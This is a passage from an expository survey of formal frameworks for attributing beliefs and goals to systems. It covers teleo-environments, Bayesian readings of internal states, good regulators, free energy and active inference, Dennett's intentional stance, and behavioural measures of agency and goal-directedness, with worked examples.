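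An observer who prefers ordinary updating can keep it by changing the attributed goal. McGregor and colleagues construct a version of each teleo-environment in which success can occur only once, and they show that every policy is as likely to succeed in it as in the original. In this version of the example, nothing the agent does in X can bring a second success, so its action matters only in Y. It can therefore be 90 per cent confident that it is in X and still choose B.

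So under one permissible attribution the agent is certain that it is not in X, while under another it is 90 per cent confident that it is. The theorem shows that an observer who has found one fitting attribution can always update it by Bayes's rule to get another that fits the system's later behaviour, although many unrelated attributions may fit that behaviour as well. It does not show that the system itself updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule.

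### Which behaviours a goal can single out

Permissibility is a weak condition, because every policy is optimal in an environment where success never occurs. A stronger condition is that the policy be the only optimal one. The teleo-environment then specifies the policy, so anyone who knows the attributed beliefs and goal can work out exactly what the system will do.

**Theorem.** A policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic.

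A random policy cannot be uniquely optimal. Suppose a walker tosses a coin one morning to decide whether to take her umbrella. Her policy is an even mixture of two others that differ only in whether she takes it that morning. Her probability of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well as hers.

For the other direction, McGregor and colleagues construct a suitable environment for any deterministic policy. At each step, the environment gives a uniformly random observation. Success also occurs with probability 3/4 at each step, as long as every action so far has followed the policy. After a single deviation, success never occurs again.

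If the walker who copies yesterday's weather keeps to her policy, the probability that she has had no success after n steps is (1/4)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero, so she is certain to succeed eventually. Someone whose first action is wrong can succeed only on the first step, with probability 3/4. Someone whose third action is the first wrong one has a 63/64 chance. Any other policy has some chance of deviating from hers before it succeeds, so hers is the only one with a success probability of 1.

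The number 3/4 is arbitrary, but it must be less than 1. If success were certain on the first step, nothing the walker did afterwards would matter, and many policies would be equally good. The observations must be random for a similar reason. If rain were impossible in the attributed environment, what she would do after rain would not affect her success, so her policy would not be the only best one.

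In ordinary language, this attribution means "she believes she must do exactly what she does, or she will fail". One can attribute the same kind of belief to a rock whose possible outputs are lying still and moving, because lying still is the only optimal policy in an environment where any movement rules out success. Armstrong and Mindermann's walker who wants only to perform the act of taking her umbrella is a similar case, but the attribution here includes beliefs as well as a goal.

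### The threat to behavioural tests

In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method for distinguishing agents from other devices by their behaviour. McGregor and colleagues show that if being an agent means behaving optimally for some goal and some beliefs, then everything is an agent. If it means behaving in the uniquely optimal way, then every deterministic system is an agent, and a person who sometimes tosses a coin to decide what to do is not. They describe this result as in a sense a "no-go theorem" for attempts to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour, though they don't find it mathematically surprising.

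Longer observation would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. The observer cannot rely on facts about the environment either, since the attributed beliefs may be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes a similar point about language models, that several attributions may predict the same behaviour and there may be no fact about which one is right.

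However, the theorem does not rule out every behavioural test, because it allows any teleo-environment as an attribution, including ones that nobody would take seriously. A test could allow only certain goals, or compare attributions by how simple they are or how well they predict. The trivial attribution is useless for prediction, since writing it down requires already knowing everything the system does. The theorem does show that such a test depends on its restrictions, which its proposer must defend. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, for example, derives limits on what an agent may do in new environments, but only by assuming that a world-model guides its behaviour.

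McGregor and colleagues also point out that very different attributions of beliefs and goals can fit the same policy. For example, a walker who wants to stay dry may have exactly the same policy as one who believes that a single departure from her routine will ruin her chances forever. By contrast, the rival readings that a representation theorem allows are related by fairly simple transformations.

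### Agents with limited memory

So far, an attribution has been permissible only if no possible policy does better. But real agents forget things and have limited time to think, so McGregor and colleagues compare a policy only with others in a chosen class, such as those that use no more than a certain amount of memory.

Acting at random can be the best way to pursue a goal, as in this version of the absent-minded driver, a problem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to leave at the second one. He has no memory, so he can't tell whether he has already passed an exit. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he always continues, he never leaves. If he instead continues with probability p at each exit, he leaves at the second with probability p × (1 − p). This is highest when p is 0.5, which gives him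 a 25 per cent chance of success.

This policy is random, yet it is uniquely optimal among the policies available to a driver without memory. The theorem about deterministic policies therefore doesn't hold for every restricted class of policies.

Value-laden filtering fails here too. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the updated teleo-environment is one in which he should exit immediately. A driver without memory who exits with probability 0.9 would do better in it than one who exits with probability 0.5. The updated attribution is therefore not permissible for the driver who exits with probability 0.5, even though the original one was.

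The earlier proof relied on switching to a better continuation partway through. Here, that switch would produce a driver who usually continues at the first exit and usually leaves at the second. Such a driver needs memory, so he is outside the class. McGregor and colleagues prove that value-laden filtering works for any class that contains every policy such a switch can produce, such as the class of all deterministic policies.

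The same failure can occur without randomness and in an agent that has some memory. In another of their examples, an agent must first give an opening signal and then keep repeating the latest symbol it has seen. It has one memory state for each symbol and none left for the signal. They argue, without a full proof, that its best policy is to give up repeating one of the symbols in order to produce the signal. After the signal, a policy that almost always repeats every symbol would do better on the rest of the task, so the original policy no longer fits the updated attribution.

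Restricting the class makes the framework more realistic, but the observer must then justify the restriction. If the class contains only the system's own policy, the observer can attribute any teleo-environment to the system. Limits on memory or computing time can therefore support an attribution only if the observer has independent evidence that the system has those limits.

### What the authors leave out

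McGregor and colleagues think the framework's most important gap is that it cannot rank attributions. Dennett holds that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others, but the framework only determines which attributions are consistent with a system's behaviour. It provides no reason to prefer the sensible walker to the perverse one. McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality may provide the answer, but they have not worked out how.

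The framework covers a single agent with a single goal, discrete time steps and finite sets of actions and observations. Proposed extensions would cover rewards, several goals and several interacting systems. The framework also leaves out the observer's own beliefs about the environment, which may differ from those the observer attributes to the system.

A teleo-environment also cannot distinguish beliefs that differ in form but are true in exactly the same possible worlds. For example, someone can be sure that a jar holds seven biscuits and still have no opinion on whether the number of biscuits squared is 49, even though the two statements are true in the same worlds. This is the problem of logical omniscience again, and it matters for behaviour because people take time to work things out and sometimes get them wrong.

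McGregor (2025), in *Embodied Sensorimotor (Hyper)intensionality*, argues that there is no easy repair. He imagines someone who thinks that Athens is probably less than 1,900 kilometres from Berlin, and Berlin probably less than 500 from Copenhagen. She knows that a direct route is never longer than a detour, yet she may still be briefly unsure whether Athens is within 2,500 kilometres of Copenhagen. One could represent her hesitation by assigning probabilities to sentences instead of possible worlds, since probabilities for sentences need not be consistent. But the actual distance determines whether a plane from Athens with fuel for 2,500 kilometres reaches Copenhagen, so a theory that assigns probabilities to sentences needs much more machinery to work out what she should do.

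## Reading internal states as beliefs

A teleo-environment describes a system only by how it behaves. An observer who can also see inside the system can ask whether its internal states work as beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) propose a test in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. The observer translates each internal state into a probability distribution over a variable hidden from the system. Whenever an input moves the system into a new state, Bayes's rule must give the new state's distribution from the old distribution and that input.

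### The consistency condition

The test applies to a machine, which consists of a set of internal states, a set of inputs, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and input. To interpret a machine, the observer supplies:

- a set of hypotheses about the hidden part of the world
- a model, which gives the probability P(s | z) of each input s if hypothesis z is true
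- an interpretation map, which assigns a belief b_m to each internal state m, where b_m(z) is the probability of hypothesis z

The interpretation is consistent if the following equation holds whenever input s can take the machine from state m to state m′:

b_m′(z) = b_m(z) × P(s | z) / Σ b_m(y) × P(s | y), summed over all hypotheses y.

If the hidden part of the world can change, the model must also include the probabilities of those changes, and the belief update must use them, as in a POMDP.

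The equation does not refer to the machine's actual surroundings, so a machine can have beliefs that are consistent but false, for example after someone moves it to a new environment. In interpreted systems, by contrast, a machine's knowledge depends on how its local states vary with the facts.

### A counter of heads and tails

Suppose a machine counts coin tosses. Its state is (h, t), where h is the number of heads so far and t the number of tails. The hidden quantity z is the coin's chance of landing heads, and the observer can describe it with a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has density proportional to z^(a−1) × (1 − z)^(b−1) for z between 0 and 1.

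Let the observer read state (h, t) as Beta(h+1, t+1), with a density proportional to z^h × (1 − z)^t. If the next toss is heads, Bayes's rule multiplies this density by z, making it proportional to z^(h+1) × (1 − z)^t. The machine moves to state (h+1, t), which the observer reads as the distribution with that same density. Tails works the same way, so the reading passes the test.

Reading (h, t) as Beta(h+5, t+5) also passes, because multiplying by z or 1 − z again raises the matching exponent by one. The two readings attribute different opinions to the same machine:

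| State | Probability of heads next, reading Beta(h+1, t+1) | Probability of heads next, reading Beta(h+5, t+5) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (3, 1) | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| (30, 10) | 0.74 | 0.70 |

On the first reading, the machine starts out believing that every bias is equally likely. On the second, it starts out moderately confident that the coin is close to fair, so the same tosses change its beliefs less. Nothing in the machine determines which of these priors it has. Any prior gives a consistent reading, since the counts contain everything about past tosses that Bayes's rule needs.

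The hypotheses can also change. In another example from Virgo and colleagues, a machine records only how many more heads than tails it has seen. They interpret its state as a belief about which of two kinds of coin is being tossed, one with a 0.75 chance of heads and the other with a 0.25 chance. Starting from even odds, each extra head triples the odds in favour of the first kind. The full counter also contains this difference, so the same interpretation works for it. Under that interpretation, state (3, 1) represents 90 per cent confidence that the coin is of the first kind.

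The test excludes some readings. For example, reading (h, t) as Beta(2h+1, t+1) counts each head double. A single head should change the belief from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(2, 1), but this reading changes it to Beta(3, 1). Virgo and colleagues think one might choose among the readings that pass by looking at a wider context, such as what the machine's designer intended or what evolution selected for.

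### Noise and impossible inputs

The test is very sensitive to noise. For a machine with separate, countable states, the equation depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Suppose the counter has a tiny chance, on every toss, of jumping to any other count. Every state is then a possible next state, and all possible next states must carry the same belief, so the counter's belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues prove that this happens whenever every input can take a machine from any state to any other. Real devices are noisy, so an observer who wants to credit them with beliefs will need a version of the test that tolerates approximate updating. Virgo and colleagues expect such versions to exist but do not supply one.

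The test is also too lenient about inputs to which a belief gives zero probability. Bayes's rule does not determine what to believe after receiving such an input, so the test allows any subsequent belief. Virgo and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that has one undecided state and two in which it is certain. If an input contradicts that certainty, the machine can move to a state chosen at random, and the reading still counts as consistent.

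This makes it possible to read any machine without randomness as always certain of its next input, with the observer choosing which input for each internal state. The counter, for example, could be read as certain before every toss that the coin will land heads. Each tail is then an impossible event, after which the observer may assign the counter any belief. The reading passes the test even if the coin lands tails a thousand times in a row. Virgo and colleagues consider adding conditions on what happens after an impossible input, but leave this for later work.

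### Adding a goal

The counter takes no actions, so it may have beliefs but has no use for a goal. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the test to machines that act. Their definition has four steps:

1. Take a machine and add a function that gives an output for each internal state.
2. Choose a POMDP whose actions are the machine's outputs and whose observations are its inputs. This means choosing its hidden states, probabilities and rewards.
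3. Choose a map from internal states to beliefs about the hidden state, and check that these beliefs follow Bayes's rule when the effects of the machine's own outputs are included.
4. Check that in every internal state, the machine's output is the best action for the belief assigned to that state.

The fourth step uses the standard solution of a POMDP. The value V(b) of a belief b is the most reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

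V(b) = max over actions a of [expected reward of a under b + γ × expected V(b′)],

where b′ is the updated belief after the next observation. An action is best if it achieves this maximum. Biehl and Virgo call a machine together with such a POMDP an agent.

As with a teleo-environment, the attributed POMDP need not match the real world, and the machine never observes the POMDP's rewards. Biehl and Virgo, unlike Dennett, ask only whether the reading is consistent, not how well it predicts. They also assume the observer already knows how the machine works inside.

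Outputs can rule out some beliefs. Suppose the counter guesses each toss in advance, choosing whichever side has come up more often, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess. Its guesses are best under both Beta(h+1, t+1) and Beta(h+5, t+5), but not under Beta(h+5, t+1), although this last reading also follows Bayes's rule. After a single tail, the counter guesses tails, but heads has a probability of 5/7 under that reading. An observer can still keep the reading by attributing the same reward to every action, because every output is then equally good.

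Biehl and Virgo's example comes from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik. It has two hidden states, two inputs and two outputs. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability of hidden state 1. The machine produces output 1 if m is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise.

Suppose m is 0.5, so the machine produces output 2. In the model, this output leaves hidden state 1 unchanged with probability 0.5 and turns hidden state 2 into hidden state 1 with probability 0.4. The predicted probability of state 1 is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45. Input 2 has probability 0.1 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, so if it arrives next, the probability of state 1 falls by Bayes's rule to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.33) = 0.12. The machine's update rule also takes m from 0.5 to 0.12. If input 2 arrives again, m falls to about 0.105, and the machine switches to output 1.

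The rewards printed with the example do not seem to fit this switching rule. If the system is certain of state 1, output 1 earns 4 and output 2 earns nothing, and later rewards are too small to make up the difference, yet the machine produces output 2. This apparent mismatch does not affect the belief updates or the definition. Any POMDP with a known optimal policy yields a machine that fits the definition, because the beliefs can serve as the machine's internal states.

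### Does every good regulator have a model?

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps something within acceptable limits. They used "model" to mean, roughly, something that behaves like a simplified copy of the system it regulates. Virgo and colleagues later argued that Conant and Ashby proved less than they claimed in the title, because their theorem covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Researchers in artificial life have also built many devices that work with no apparent model inside.

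Virgo and colleagues replace the simplified copy with a map from internal states to beliefs. Each belief is a set of environment states that the agent considers possible, with no probabilities attached. After acting and receiving an input, the agent works out which states could have followed from these and keeps the ones that fit the input. It may also forget, adding possibilities back.

The definition of regulation uses pairs (m, e) of an agent state and an environment state. The observer chooses a good set G, containing the pairs that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. Suppose a thermostat has two states, on and off. The room warms by one degree per step when it is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor reports "low" if the new temperature is below 20 degrees and "high" otherwise,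 and the thermostat turns on or off accordingly. Success means keeping the room between 18 and 21 degrees. The left-hand columns of this table form a suitable R:

| Thermostat | Room now | Room next | Sensor | Thermostat next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 18 | 19 | low | on |
| on | 19 | 20 | high | off |
| off | 20 | 19 | low | on |
| off | 21 | 20 | high | off |

To find the thermostat's beliefs, we list the temperatures that R pairs with each of its states. It believes that the room is at 18 or 19 degrees when it is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. If it is on, then after a step of heating the room must be at 19 or 20, and the report "low" rules out 20. The thermostat stays on, so its new belief is "18 or 19". This belief is consistent because it includes 19, but the thermostat has lost the information that 18 is impossible.

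The theorem is that this always works. An agent is a good regulator with a given G and R exactly when three things are true of the beliefs taken from R:

- They update consistently.
- They never include an environment state in which the agent would be failing.
- At least one of them is not empty.

The proof is short because the system never leaves R exactly when every environment state the agent considers possible is followed by one it considers possible at the next step. The result also covers agents that regulate themselves, such as an animal keeping its body temperature steady, and the attributed beliefs are still about the environment. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) had reached a related result in control theory in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, but it required a controller that could fully observe what it controlled.

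The theorem establishes less than the word "model" suggests. A doorstop that holds a door open is a good regulator with a single internal state, so its belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that it has a model but call the model trivial. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as she eliminates suspects. Because a model can be trivial, they reject Conant and Ashby's advice to design a regulator by first building a model. They do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, and their proof covers only systems without randomness.

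The observer has to choose where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which R to use. For example, the thermostat's R could also include "on at 20" and "off at 19". When on, the thermostat would then believe that the room is between 18 and 20 degrees, though neither the device nor the goal has changed.

### Free energy as a bound on surprise

Friston's free energy principle also treats internal states as beliefs, but it allows approximate updating. Levine explains the mathematics using a POMDP. Exact use of Bayes's rule requires a sum over all hidden states, which is expensive when there are many. The agent therefore chooses its belief q from a limited family of distributions, and scores each candidate by its variational free energy:

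F(q, s) = KL(q ‖ p) − log P(s).

Here s is the observation, P(s) is the probability the agent gave it beforehand, and p is the belief that Bayes's rule would give. −log P(s) is called surprise because it is large when the observation was improbable. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log (q(z)/p(z)). It measures how badly p approximates q, and is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. F is therefore never smaller than the surprise, and the allowed belief with the lowest F is the one closest to p.

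Take the walker who thinks rain 60 per cent likely and then sees a dark sky, which she expected with probability 0.6. Her surprise is −log 0.6, or about 0.51 using natural logarithms, and Bayes's rule gives rain a probability of 0.8. Suppose she can hold only three levels of confidence:

| Belief in rain | Divergence from the exact belief | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
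| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.55 |

She adopts 0.7. If she could also hold 0.8, the divergence would be zero and the free energy F would equal her surprise. She can compare the candidates without knowing the exact belief, because F also equals the average under q of log q(z) − log P(s, z). This average uses the joint probability of the observation and each hidden state, but not the computationally demanding sum.

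### A goal as a probability distribution

Active inference extends this idea from belief to action. The agent's goal is a probability distribution g over observations, which gives high probability to the observations it would like to receive. For example, a creature that needs a body temperature of 37 degrees has a g concentrated around 37. Feeling cold is surprising relative to g, so the creature puts on a coat. The agent picks a policy with a low expected free energy:

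expected free energy = Σ E[−log g(s_t)] − Σ I(z_t; s_t), with both sums over time steps t.

I(z_t; s_t) is the mutual information between the hidden state and the observation, or how much the agent expects the observation to tell it.

The first part is ordinary utility in another notation. If we define the utility of a sequence of observations as u = Σ log g(s_t), then minimising the first part maximises expected utility. Conversely, any bounded utility for single observations equals log g plus a constant for some g. If being wet has utility 0 and being dry has utility 2, then g gives "wet" a probability of 0.12 and "dry" 0.88. However, g covers only what the agent observes, so it cannot represent the preferences of someone who wants her friend to stay dry even if she will never find out whether he did.

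The second part has no equivalent in ordinary utility theory. An expected utility maximiser values information only if it might improve a later decision. If the umbrella is strapped to the walker's arm, she has no decision to make about it, so a glance at the sky has no value to her. In active inference, the glance still has a value of about 0.13, the mutual information between the sky and the rain. Levine describes valuing information directly in this way as a substitute for planning ahead that takes less computation.

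The information term also makes the unit of utility matter, although that unit is arbitrary in expected utility theory. Suppose glancing lowers the walker's utility by 0.1. She looks, because the information term adds 0.13. If we double all her utilities, glancing lowers her utility by 0.2 but the information term still adds only 0.13, so she no longer looks.

A well-known objection is that a creature trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing in it would surprise the creature. Levine gives the two standard answers. The first is that the creature measures surprise against g, not against its own predictions, so a creature that needs food finds an endless absence of food very surprising. The second is that a dark room provides little information. These answers meet the objection, but they use g as a utility function, which someone has to supply because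 the wish to avoid surprise does not by itself determine what a creature wants.

### Markov blankets and the search for one reading

Friston and his colleagues also apply the theory to physical systems that nobody has yet described as agents. They divide the world into external states, internal states, and a boundary of sensory and active states called a Markov blanket. A recent version requires the internal and external states to be statistically independent given the state of the blanket. This independence must hold in the system's stationary distribution, which gives the long-run probabilities of all its states.

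Virgo and colleagues explain how this yields a belief for each internal state. For every blanket state, they calculate the average internal state and the average external state that go with it, which links internal states to external ones. Suppose that when a mercury thermometer's bulb is at 20 degrees, the column averages 80 millimetres and the room averages 20.5 degrees. An 80-millimetre column then represents a bell-shaped distribution of room temperatures centred on 20.5 degrees. The method assumes that each average internal state is linked to only one average external state, but this might not hold. If two bulb temperatures went with the same average column length but different average room temperatures, that length would not represent a single distribution.

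This method takes the model from the system's actual surroundings, so it selects one reading where the consistency test allows many. Similarly, one could settle the coin counter's prior by finding out how biased the coins around it are. But as Biehl and Virgo point out, the system's model of how the world works then cannot be wrong. This makes it hard to describe Levine's delivery drone, whose map puts the customer's address on a highway. The method also requires the system and its surroundings to have a stationary distribution, which the consistency test does not.

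Critics have concentrated on the blanket itself. One difficulty is that the term can refer to two conditions. A 2019 version of the theory uses the causal condition that external states influence internal states only through the blanket. The other condition is that internal and external states are statistically independent given the current blanket state. Virgo and colleagues note that this independence does not rule out direct influence of external states on internal states.

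The causal condition does not guarantee independence either. Suppose a device stores the last ten tosses of a coin, and someone occasionally replaces the coin with one of a different bias. The coin affects the device only through the tosses. But if we know only the latest toss, the nine earlier ones in the device's memory give further evidence about the coin's bias, so the device's internal state is not independent of the bias given the latest toss. The device's memory of past tosses makes it natural to say that it has a belief about the coin, but here it also prevents the latest toss from being a Markov blanket in the statistical sense.

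Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, raised several problems with a 2013 version of the argument. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of the observations "are correct and none confound the FEP". They discuss how the parts of a system with a blanket may influence one another, and distinguish exact from approximate Bayesian inference. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) adds a criticism based on two standard physical models of systems out of equilibrium. This matters because living things are always out of equilibrium. Defenders have responded by looking for weaker conditions. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a commentary on another critique, cites work on "weak" Markov blankets in large systems whose parts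 have few connections.

Biehl and Virgo also mention a proposal by Thomas Parr, one of Friston's co-authors, in which the model need not come from the actual environment. The theory could then describe the drone with the bad map, but it would no longer single out one interpretation, so an observer would again need some other reason to prefer one.

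## Testing whether goals predict behaviour

Many different teleo-environments or interpretation maps can fit the same system, because they only have to be consistent with it. Dennett's criterion is stricter, because the attributed beliefs and desires must help predict what the system does. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) applies this criterion to the lectern in his lecture room. The lectern could be said to believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett still rules the lectern out, because he already knew it would not move and chose the belief and desire to fit. For people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance often gives predictions that no other practical method can.

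### Patterns that are really there

The word "practical" seems to make belief depend on how intelligent the observer is. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. They would not need the intentional stance, so perhaps people are believers only relative to less intelligent observers.

Dennett replies that the Martians would miss what different actions have in common. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials. But countless other finger movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. Unless the Martians describe what people believe and want, they can't see that all these movements place the same order. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is, in Dennett's words, "perfectly objective".

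Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact account of what the Martians miss. One example is a picture with ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form vertical bars. Listing the colour of every dot, which Dennett calls the bit map, takes 900 bits. A shorter message would state the rule and list the exceptions. If nine dots have the wrong colour, listing their positions takes about 90 bits, at about ten bits each. If half the dots are wrong, the rule saves nothing. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone finds it.

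Two observers can find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret Ella differently and bet on what she will do. Their predictions mostly agree, but sometimes one expects her to order steak and the other lobster. Each allows for some errors, and both make money in the long run. Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. Astrology fails this betting test, since no one has become rich by betting on its predictions.

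If a description of behaviour is shorter than the bit map, the behaviour has a pattern, but the pattern need not involve a goal. For example, "It never moves" is a very short description of the lectern's behaviour. To justify attributing a goal, an observer also has to compare the description that uses the goal with other short descriptions.

### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They consider two families of hypotheses. In one, the system is a device, which maps its inputs directly to outputs. In the other, it is an agent, which chooses its outputs to achieve some goal, with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, Bayes's rule gives

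P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability that the agent family gave to the system's outputs, given its inputs, and M_d is the probability that the device family gave to them. Each of these is a weighted average over all the hypotheses in the family. A family that could accommodate almost any behaviour therefore gives little probability to the behaviour that actually occurs.

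Suppose an observer watches the walker for twelve days, three each of drizzle, downpour, snow and sun. She takes her umbrella every day except the sunny ones. In the device family, she has a fixed chance of taking it in each kind of weather, and the observer starts out treating all values of that chance as equally likely. Three identical choices in one kind of weather then have a probability of 1/4, so all twelve choices have a probability of (1/4)⁴ = 1/256. The agent family contains a single goal, to be properly equipped for the weather, and a single unknown error rate. Twelve correct choices then have a probability of 1/13. If the two families start out equally likely, the probability that she is an agent is now (1/13) / (1/13 + 1/256), or about 0.95. The agent family gives her behaviour a higher probability because her choices in drizzle help to predict her choices in snow, while in the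 device family each response has to be estimated separately.

The lectern is only ever in one situation. If it could either stay or move, and the permitted goal is to stay, both families give a probability of 1/(n + 1) to it staying still for n steps, so the probability that it is an agent remains at one half however long anyone watches. This fits Dennett's verdict, because the goal predicts the lectern's behaviour perfectly well but no better than the alternative does.

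Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that an experimenter moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds to what is in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ possible deterministic rules. An agent has the goal of reaching one particular balloon. The table gives the surprise (−log probability) of the whole path under each family, device and agent. A lower number means a better fit, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

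| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

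The method still classifies the inefficient route to the blue balloon as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reaction would be unlikely to get there. For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch goals partway through. If they require a single goal throughout, the agent family's surprise rises from 30.3 to 92.1 and the method favours the device family. The 92 per cent probability that a device produced the random path means little, because the method has to divide all the probability between the two families even when neither predicts anything. Neither does here, since guessing uniformly among the four moves would have given a surprise of 138.6.

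The result for the wall-following path also depends on which goals the agent family contains. The four permitted goals did not include avoiding walls, although Orseau and colleagues mention that one might be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls". Adding this goal might have narrowed the gap without closing it, because it does not determine which way to turn.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

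*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded score instead of a choice between two families. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than a uniform guess does.

To say what behaviour a goal predicts, they consider every expected utility the system could achieve, from the worst to the best. For each one, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a family of policies that covers every level of competence and assumes as little else as possible. In a Markov decision process, it consists of softmax policies like those in inverse reinforcement learning, with a parameter β that measures how strongly the system favours better actions. The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

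MEG_U(π) = max over q of E_π[Σ (log q(d | s) − log(1/n))], summed over the system's decisions.

Here q ranges over the family for U, d is the act the system chooses in situation s, n is the number of acts available, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. Reaching the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the policy in the family that best predicts its behaviour does the same, which corresponds to β = log 2. The average log probability of that policy is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, and that of a uniform guess is log 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at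 random scores 0.

The score measures how strongly the mouse's behaviour favours a goal-directed policy over a random one. Each time the perfect mouse reaches the cheese, the odds in favour of its goal-directed policy double, so ten trials raise them by a factor of 1,024. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance, though MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Multiplying all utilities by the same number does not change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. If β were fixed at 1, the perfect mouse would seem more goal-directed when the same cheese was given a utility of 2 instead of 1.

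If the observer does not know the utility function, the score is the highest that any function in a chosen class achieves. The class can contain every utility function over some target variable. If that variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three cases: the mouse prefers getting it, prefers not getting it, or is indifferent.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about means and ends. If the walker's umbrella affects her health only through whether she gets wet, then her score for wetness is at least as high as her score for health. An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal in its near-term means, but cannot tell from the score which of the two the walker wants for its own sake.

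Their experiments use CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and wind sometimes blows the agent towards it. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal region and measured the best policy for each size. The column for an unknown utility function shows averages over several runs, which used a small neural network to search for the function over grid squares that best predicted the behaviour.

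| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for an unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score mostly falls as the goal gets larger, because a larger goal is easier to reach and reaching it is weaker evidence of trying, but it rises slightly at the end. The second column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and so behaves as if it wanted only those. In the first row, the search should have done at least as well as the true reward if the class it searched included that reward. It probably got stuck, which is why MacDermott and colleagues describe its results as lower bounds.

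In the other experiment, the agent chose at random on some steps. The score for the true reward fell to 2.4 when one step in ten was random, and to 0.2 when half were. The drop was probably so steep because the softmax family assigns low probability to serious mistakes, while an agent choosing at random is as likely to step towards the cliff as to take a harmless detour. Orseau and colleagues assume that all of an agent's mistakes are equally likely, so their method would probably penalise the same behaviour less.

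### Does either measure escape the trivial goal?

Any deterministic policy is optimal for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Dennett discusses a similar trick in a footnote to *Real Patterns*. Giving every picture of 900 dots its own name and transmitting only the name would save nothing, because there are so many possible pictures that the names would have to be as long as the bit map. Similarly, "do exactly what I do" is short only because it leaves out what the system does. Once an observer spells that out, the trivial goal has no advantage over a direct description of the behaviour.

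MEG does not penalise long goals, so it needs another way to guard against goals that just restate the behaviour. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese but the maximum of 0.69 for the goal of moving left. MacDermott and colleagues accept that if the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions. They conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

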